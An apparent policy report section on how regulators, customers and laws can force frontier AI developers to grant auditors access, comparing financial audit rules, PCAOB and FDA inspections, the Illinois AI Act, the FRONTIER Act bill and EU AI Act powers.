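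Unravelling also depends on buyers caring about what an audit would show. A company that buys a coding assistant cares whether the assistant deletes its files. It has less reason to pay extra for a model that is unlikely to help a stranger build a weapon, because the harm would mostly fall on other people.

Even buyers who care may not be suspicious enough of a company that discloses nothing. In laboratory experiments, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people thought too well of players who disclosed nothing. The economist Alan Mathios found something similar in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings printed the fat content and most makers of fatty dressings did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required a label, so shoppers had not been assuming the worst about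 unlabelled dressings. A regulator or a large customer can correct for this by announcing in advance how it will treat a refusal to be audited.

### What happens when a company restricts its financial auditor

Many American companies hired auditors before the law required them to, but market pressure had not led every company to do so. The economist George Benston found that more than four in five companies on the New York Stock Exchange had an outside auditor in 1926, several years before Congress passed the first federal securities laws.

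International auditing standards now prescribe how an auditor should respond to a scope limitation. Suppose a company won't let its auditor contact the customers who supposedly owe it money. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction, raises the matter with the board and looks for other evidence, such as later payments from those customers. If that fails and the possible error is serious but confined to one area, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, approving the accounts except for the part that couldn't be checked. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor either resigns, where the law allows it, or issues a disclaimer of opinion, declaring that it can't tell whether the accounts are right.

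When a company refuses its auditor access, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which declines to vouch for the accounts but makes no finding against the company. International and American standards reserve an adverse opinion for auditors who have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless cite those standards as precedents for their proposal that AI auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. In financial auditing, other institutions impose the penalty for a refusal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, does not accept a disclaimer in place of the audited accounts that listed companies have to file, and a company that fails to file them can lose its listing.

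An AI auditor could do the same by reporting that it cannot support a developer's safety claim, without asserting that the model is dangerous. That statement would be easier to defend than an accusation, and customers who had already decided not to buy without an audit opinion could act on it.

Financial auditors must also turn down an assignment if the proposed restrictions would force them to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires them to accept it. AI evaluators have no equivalent rule. They also have less bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes their conditions can usually go without an audit.

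A listed American company must announce its auditor's departure within four business days and describe any recent substantive disagreements with the auditor. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and publish the letter. British law requires the departing auditor of a listed company to state its reasons. Participants in METR's pilot in early 2026, by contrast, could leave without the public learning of it.

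Investors take these announcements seriously. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, because it could no longer rely on what management told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of the board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct, and the company filed its overdue accounts with a new auditor the following February. If the committee was right, investors had wrongly suspected the company.

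Compulsory audits create a further problem, because a company that only needs a signature may prefer the least demanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier developers, so AI auditors will find it hard to avoid the same dependence as long as developers pay for their own audits.

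### A private auditor's right of access under British law

In Britain, a financial auditor has a legal right to information as well as the threat of a bad report. Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor may also require any officer or employee to provide the information or explanations it thinks necessary for its duties. This right extends to British subsidiaries. If the auditor requests information from a subsidiary abroad, section 500 requires the parent company to take all reasonable steps to obtain it. Communications protected by legal privilege are exempt.

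Section 501 makes some failures to cooperate a crime. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who fails to answer promptly also commits an offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable, but the maximum fine is only £1,000. The Act also preserves the auditor's right to seek an injunction, a court order to comply.

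The auditor therefore has statutory standing even though it is a private firm. It doesn't have to persuade a regulator to act, or prove a financial loss as it would in a contract claim for damages. The small fine is unlikely to deter a large company, but the company also knows that it might not get a clean audit opinion if it keeps refusing.

A legislature could give AI auditors a similar right, covering training records, model versions and interviews with engineers. The existing right would not be enough, because a financial auditor at a British AI company can ask what a training run cost but would rarely need to ask what behaviour the run rewarded in order to check the accounts.

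### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. Chinese authorities resisted its inspections for years, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The audit firms could not satisfy both governments, because American law required them to show inspectors papers that Chinese law did not let them hand over. Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York throughout, although by 2021 the board had never managed a full inspection of an audit firm based in mainland China, as Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations* recounts.

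Congress changed the consequences of blocking inspections in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, but it gave inspectors no power to enter an office in Shanghai. According to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the Act required the board to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevented complete inspections or investigations. After such a finding, the SEC had to demand extra disclosures from companies that used the affected audit firms, and after three consecutive years it had to ban trading in those companies' shares.

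The PCAOB defined complete access in advance. Its inspectors had to be able to choose which audits to examine, obtain and keep the documents they needed, and otherwise work according to the board's own rules. In December 2021 the board found that the positions taken by Chinese authorities made this impossible in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the board in August 2022. It let the inspectors select any audit without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted papers, and question the audit firms' staff directly. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, such as the cost of the listing, but leaving also meant that future audits of their accounts would not have to be open to American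 inspectors.

The inspectors arrived in Hong Kong in September. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reported that about 200 companies risked removal from American exchanges if the visit failed, and that the board's chair, Erica Williams, insisted on full access. The inspectors spent nine weeks on site, and on 15 December 2022 the board voted to withdraw its 2021 findings. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), issued the same day, noted that compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". Williams also credited Congress. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) called access to American capital markets "a privilege and not a right".

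Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023) explained that the vote restarted the countdown to delisting. But later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so China had less time to withhold cooperation before its companies faced a ban.

The inspections found problems that years of refusal had hidden. Aaron Nicodemus of Compliance Week reported that seven of the first eight audits the board reviewed had "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies. According to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*, the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm in July 2025 over work that included audits of Luckin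 Coffee.

American officials still doubt that the access is complete. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had asked new board members to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Atkins told senators that the members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described this as the first visit to China by a head of the board. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side would not lower its inspection standards and regarded continued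 full access as essential.

This is good evidence that the threat of losing a market can make a government open files it had kept closed. The threat worked before the SEC had banned any company under the Act, probably because Beijing did not want some 200 companies to lose their American investors. But the agreement came 20 months after the Act, and companies that valued secrecy more than a listing could leave. The United States could also have carried out its threat, since its stock markets would have survived the loss of those companies. A government that relies on one of the few frontier developers might find it harder to stop buying from it.

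### The American rule on drug makers that obstruct inspectors

American drug law has its own adverse inference. Since 2012, section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" of the factory or refuses to let inspectors in. "Adulterated" normally means contaminated or made under poor conditions, but under this rule the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug. The FDA can block adulterated drugs at the border and ask a court to seize them or stop their sale. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

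The rule covers more than refusing entry. FDA's guidance for companies, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), gives the example of a factory that leaves an investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents or staff. A company that postpones a scheduled inspection without a reasonable explanation also risks having its products classed as adulterated. But it may require investigators to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, and it may take longer to produce records that are numerous or need translation.

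The FDA used the rule against Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients, in a 2016 warning letter. The letter described employees standing shoulder to shoulder to keep an investigator out of a laboratory. *FDA Warns Drug, Device Firms Against Delaying, Limiting Facility Inspections*, an alert from the law firm King & Spalding, also describes several years of tough FDA responses to companies that were unwilling to share documents.

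RAPS's *Stakeholders want clarity from FDA on circumstances for delaying or limiting inspections* reported that a medical device association and the eye-care company Alcon had asked for more latitude and a clearer account of what counts as a reasonable explanation for delaying or limiting an inspection. An AI version of the inspection rules would need the same clarification, because a developer may sincerely withhold a training log to protect a trade secret, and someone would have to decide whether that reason is adequate. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes.

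The FDA's rule depends on the government's existing control over which drugs companies may sell. American developers don't need federal approval to release a model, so Congress would first have to make the right to sell one conditional. The European Union already has powers to restrict a model's availability on its market. In the United States, making a permit conditional on inspection would also raise constitutional questions.

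### Developers with no listing or product to lose

A privately held developer can't be delisted for refusing an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both considering going public, and the SEC or an exchange might in principle require newly listed companies to undergo a safety audit as well as a financial one. But a developer that objected could stay private for longer if investors kept funding it. Those investors could require an audit as a condition of funding, though the developer may then take money from investors who don't.

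If a company uses a model only internally but sells other products, customers can apply their condition to the whole company instead of the model. A government department, for example, could refuse to buy even a developer's safest product until an auditor had examined its internal models. The FDA's rule similarly covers every drug from a factory that obstructs an inspection. Brundage and colleagues also favour auditing whole companies, partly because a developer's public model may be well controlled while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the business.

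That approach fails if the developer sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence, a private AI company, as an example of a developer that does not prioritise outside deployment. Such a company still needs money, chips, electricity and computing power. A cloud provider could require an audit before renting out enough computing power for a large training run, but a rival could win the contract by not requiring one. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so this condition would have little effect on them. A government could impose the same condition on every data centre, but it would need a law authorising it to do so.

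### The test case when market access depends on an audit

The developer in the test case can still refuse all three requests. What it loses depends on what its customers, its insurer or the law required beforehand.

The three requests belong to an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. A developer that refused them all might still pass an AAL-1 audit, which relies on the company's own account and a limited set of documents. A customer whose contract requires only "an independent audit" might then go ahead with the purchase, but one that had specified AAL-2 would receive a disclaimer or no report, and could cancel.

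An AAL-2 audit takes months, so even a cooperative developer could not complete one in three weeks. A customer that requires this level has to say so long before the release, and the developer has to let the auditor in while it is still training the model. The developer would then have time to dispute requests for logs and interviews, and the auditor would have time to read the answers.

If a rule like the FDA's applied to AI, a developer could not lawfully sell its model after an unjustified refusal. The developer would probably say that the logs are too large to hand over quickly, that the version without refusal training doesn't exist, and that its engineers are busy with the launch. A regulator could allow more time for all of these reasons without weakening the audit, because the release would have to wait too.

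The auditor would still have none of the three items unless the developer changed its mind. A developer that did not need the customers who insist on an audit would release the model to everyone else.

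## The view that a statute is needed: American audit laws and bills

Some people want legislatures to make audits compulsory, because a developer that can do without cautious customers still has to obey the law. A legal duty continues even if the developer changes its mind about cooperating, and a public official can take the developer to court for breaking it.

Illinois passed such a law in 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and blamed Congress for failing to pass a similar law. The law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

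A public enforcer also has an easier case than an auditor who sues under a contract. The auditor has to prove its own loss, while an attorney general seeking a statutory penalty only has to prove that the developer broke the law.

A statute can bind rival developers from the same date, so careful ones don't bear costs that others avoid. It can also set common audit terms without the antitrust risk developers would face if they agreed on terms themselves. These advantages may be one reason OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal audit bill. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that support.

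### Why opponents object

Illinois has each developer write its own safety framework, which the auditor then uses as the standard. This leaves room for better methods, which addresses opponents' fear that a statute will fix test methods that soon go out of date, but a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass. The FRONTIER Act would let auditors propose their own methods to the Commerce Department, which would have to revoke an auditor's licence if its methods became obsolete.

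Opponents also point to the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence of what audits cost. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that audits would cost each developer at most several million dollars a year.

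CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about inconsistent rules. He warned that states might define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Illinois audit duty spares small businesses because it applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But if other states wrote their own audit rules, a large developer might need several audits of the same safety practices.

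A third objection is that large developers may shape the rules to suit themselves. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper in September 2026 that warns of capture, in which an industry gains control over its overseers. The paper also warns of "regulatory moats", Broadband Breakfast reported, which are rules that established companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it, since a company may also support a rule because the rule is sensible.

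Bogen doubts that testing alone is enough, because outside testers can't make a company change its behaviour. The FRONTIER Act would only partly meet this objection. The largest developers would have 14 days to tell their auditor how they will carry out its recommendations, and the auditor would judge whether the plan is adequate. But the bill doesn't expressly require developers to follow the auditor's advice.

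### What the Illinois Act requires

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

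From the same date, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework would make the developer's models safe.

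The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. A developer could dispute what is reasonably necessary, and the Act provides no quick way to settle that. "Materials" clearly includes documents and may include a model, but the word doesn't naturally describe a conversation with an engineer.

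The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can, for example, restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read everything on its premises. These precautions are sensible for files that would be valuable to a rival. But the Act sets no express limit on how strict the protocols may be, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare thousands of log entries.

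Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a copy and a summary. It may redact the copy as needed to protect the same interests or comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those interests allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still give them a redacted version. An official deciding whether to sue might therefore never see the passage that would justify a lawsuit. The Act exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters expected officials to obtain some. However, it gives officials no right to demand one.

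### What a refusal would cost in Illinois

The Act's penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have an independent audit performed, but it doesn't mention denying an auditor access. The clause also covers developers that don't publish or submit required documents, make misleading statements, fail to report critical safety incidents or break their own frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly left the audit and penalty clauses unchanged between the engrossed bill (the version prepared for a final vote in the first chamber) and the Act that Pritzker signed.

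The attorney general could still argue that a developer that withholds necessary evidence has not had an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)", since that subsection includes the right of access. The developer would answer that it hired an auditor and published a signed report, and that a court should not add an offence to a penalty clause. Both readings are plausible, and no court is likely to choose between them before the first audits in 2028.

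The attorney general would have a stronger case if the auditor refused to sign. The developer would then have no proper report to publish, and the penalty clause does cover failure to publish one. This gives the auditor some of the leverage of a financial auditor who declines to give an opinion on a company's accounts. But the developer could look for another auditor who would accept less evidence.

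The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The penalty doesn't grow with each day an audit failure continues, although a developer that fails to file the separate registration statement can owe $1,000 a day. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the Act creates no private right of action, so an auditor can't use it to sue for access. The Act doesn't mention injunctions, though it preserves remedies under other laws. An Illinois auditor has weaker statutory standing than a British financial auditor, who can ask a court to order the company to comply.

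An employee could report a suspected violation to the attorney general. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list the auditor. If managers withhold a log from the auditor, an engineer who gives it to the attorney general as evidence of a violation is protected, but one who gives it directly to the auditor may not be. Some engineers will notice this difference after OpenAI dismissed researchers who had been in contact with outside evaluators.

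### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would close many of these gaps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

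The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. An IVO would have to decide both whether a developer keeps its promises and whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying this test requires difficult judgements, and an IVO could accept a serious risk if it expected the model to do enough good.

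| | Illinois annual audit | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with an express right to unredacted material |
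| Maximum penalty for denying access | None named; $1 million for a first failure to have the audit performed | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | The same |

A developer could still impose security protocols on an IVO, but only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its scope or access in its report. It would send the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before officials saw it. The department and the US attorney general could also demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

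If a developer denied access, the IVO could refer the violation to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme. These officials could seek daily penalties and an injunction ordering the developer to comply. The IVO could not sue under the bill, so it might have no remedy if the US attorney general declined to act, especially if no state had joined.

The developer would still choose its own IVO, and the bill would not stop it from replacing a demanding one. The Commerce Department could limit this through its licensing and conflict-of-interest rules. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would discourage lenient assessments, but the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits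 over catastrophic harm, giving them less reason to be careful.

The bill also gives the commerce secretary a stronger power for emergencies, to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90 days. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. But refusing an audit is not enough to justify an order. The secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, which may be in the logs that the developer refuses to hand over.

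### Whether federal law would replace the state audits

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law by stopping states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

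The bill came out of a longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objects to the three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in the debate Keith reported. The introduced version of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit.

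Preemption could temporarily leave developers without a compulsory audit. If the introduced bill became law in July 2027, it would block the first Illinois audits, due from January 2028, but large developers would have until July 2028 to hire a federal auditor. Congress could prevent this gap by leaving state audit laws in force until the federal audits begin.

In November, Trahan published an outline of a proposal to make the federal rules a minimum, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. More protective state laws would survive, so courts might have to decide which law is more protective. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors better access, but the Illinois Act would cover a high-revenue developer that spent too little on AI to meet the federal threshold.

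The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the start of December 2026. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

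If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. An audit law will probably need some Republican support, and President Trump could veto it.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties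 group, says the FTC has no authority to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Illinois Act remains valid unless Congress or a court overrides it.

Political pressure can stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

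### California's bills and proposals for mandatory government reviews

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, also concern independent checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, neither bill required developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 would have offered developers voluntary certification by state-approved private bodies, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Such rules may make audits more trustworthy, but a developer can still refuse an audit unless another law requires one.

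Some members of Congress want government testers to examine models before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released a model without complying. Opponents reportedly blocked a Senate bill on mandatory reviews on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump and the developers signed their voluntary Accord.

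MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that followed in November, the American AI Security Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before releasing the model. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

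Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His approach, like a rule modelled on the FDA's, would make delay less useful to a developer. But an agency without enough qualified staff might miss its deadline and lose its power to hold the model back. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 also allows government access for up to 30 days, but only if the developer agrees, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

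### Powers the government already has

The federal government can demand some information from developers without an audit law. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in support of national defence, lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony when needed to administer or enforce the Act. A court can order a company to comply. Someone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

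President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Act to require companies developing the most powerful AI models to submit reports, including their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal lasted only until 30 September 2025, so any demand in December 2026 would depend on a later extension.

Even with an extension in force, section 705 is not a general audit power, because the government has to connect its demand to national defence and the results go to officials rather than an outside auditor. But it covers testimony as well as records, so a president worried about a model could use it to question engineers under oath. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency action would probably not prevent this, because they apply to restrictions on a model, not to requests for information.

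The FTC can itself compel companies to provide information in two ways. When it is investigating a possible violation, such as a deceptive claim about safety, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. OpenAI received one in 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT and the company's handling of personal data. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners about their deals.

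A developer can object to a civil investigative demand by asking the FTC to withdraw or narrow it, normally within 20 days. If the FTC refuses and the developer still won't comply, it must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC must keep most of what it receives confidential. The FTC's powers could expose a false safety claim, but they would rarely give METR or another private auditor the evidence it had asked for.

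### The test case in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act

The Illinois Act does not help the auditor in the test case before 2028. From 2028, the auditor can demand the training logs if it needs them to check the developer's framework, for instance because the developer promised there to investigate warning signs during training. The auditor might also obtain a saved version of the model without refusal training, but the Act does not require the developer to make one. The Act gives the auditor no clear right to interview staff.

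If the developer refuses all three requests, the auditor can withhold its signature and alert the attorney general. But the audit is annual and isn't tied to the release date. If this year's report is not due for five months, the developer can release the model in three weeks and argue about access later. On release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. It risks a penalty if it misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.

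Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to give its IVO all the logs and interviews the assessment reasonably required. The IVO could also ask for a saved version of the model without refusal training, though a court might hesitate to make the developer build one. Managers would have to make their engineers available but could still coach them on what to say.

Refusing one request for the whole three weeks could cost up to $21 million. If a court treated the three requests as separate violations, the maximum would be $63 million. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction before the release. The bill would let the government obtain an injunction without proving irreparable harm in a case about an emergency order. It doesn't make the same exception for a dispute over access, so the attorney general might have to argue irreparable harm as the release date approached.

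The developer could still release the model on schedule, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't make release conditional on a completed assessment. The commerce secretary could block the release only with evidence of imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to disclose the refusal in its next report, which might not be due for another six months.

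## The European Union's power to demand access to a model

The European Union already has some of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would create. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models under the 2024 AI Act. The Commission can appoint private experts to examine a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses to let them.

The experts act on the Commission's behalf. They have no right of access of their own and can't sue a developer that shuts them out, so they are in a weaker position than a British financial auditor. But the developer doesn't choose them, whereas very large online platforms choose their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act. The developer also can't lawfully end the experts' work by withdrawing its consent.

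The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, as the certification company Nemko explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

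### From a request for information to a fine

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the technical documents that developers must keep and any further information it needs to check whether they comply. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the developer must answer, either itself or through its lawyers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that the Commission can fine a developer for refusing, whatever the information would have shown.

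In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has let companies withhold answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, but not existing documents. A developer would probably claim the same protection under the AI Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request, so that the two can try to agree on what the AI Office needs. The dialogue is optional, and the Act doesn't list declining to take part among the grounds for a fine.

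If the information a developer provides is not enough to judge compliance, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without requesting information first, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

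*Article 93* lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that blocks the evaluation may therefore block this step too. The Commission could still tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, because those measures only have to be "necessary and appropriate". But the Commission might have to defend those measures in court without the evidence an evaluation would have produced.

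A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to provide information, give access or take a corrective measure. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy after an outright refusal. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply before imposing a fine.

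### What the Commission can demand, and how a developer can object

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can request. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access through a programming interface, the kind a business customer has, or ask for the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it. It may ask for everything the developer's employees can access, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. METR's access at Anthropic is narrower because it excludes the model architecture.

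The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could object, for example, that experts testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks don't need its source code. But the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the experts do. This keeps the developer from learning which weaknesses they suspect.

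The Commission normally finds experts through a public call and can keep a standing list of them. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against METR and Apollo.

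A developer that doubts an expert's independence or competence can send the Commission "reasoned observations" but can't veto the expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't qualify. The regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the observations.

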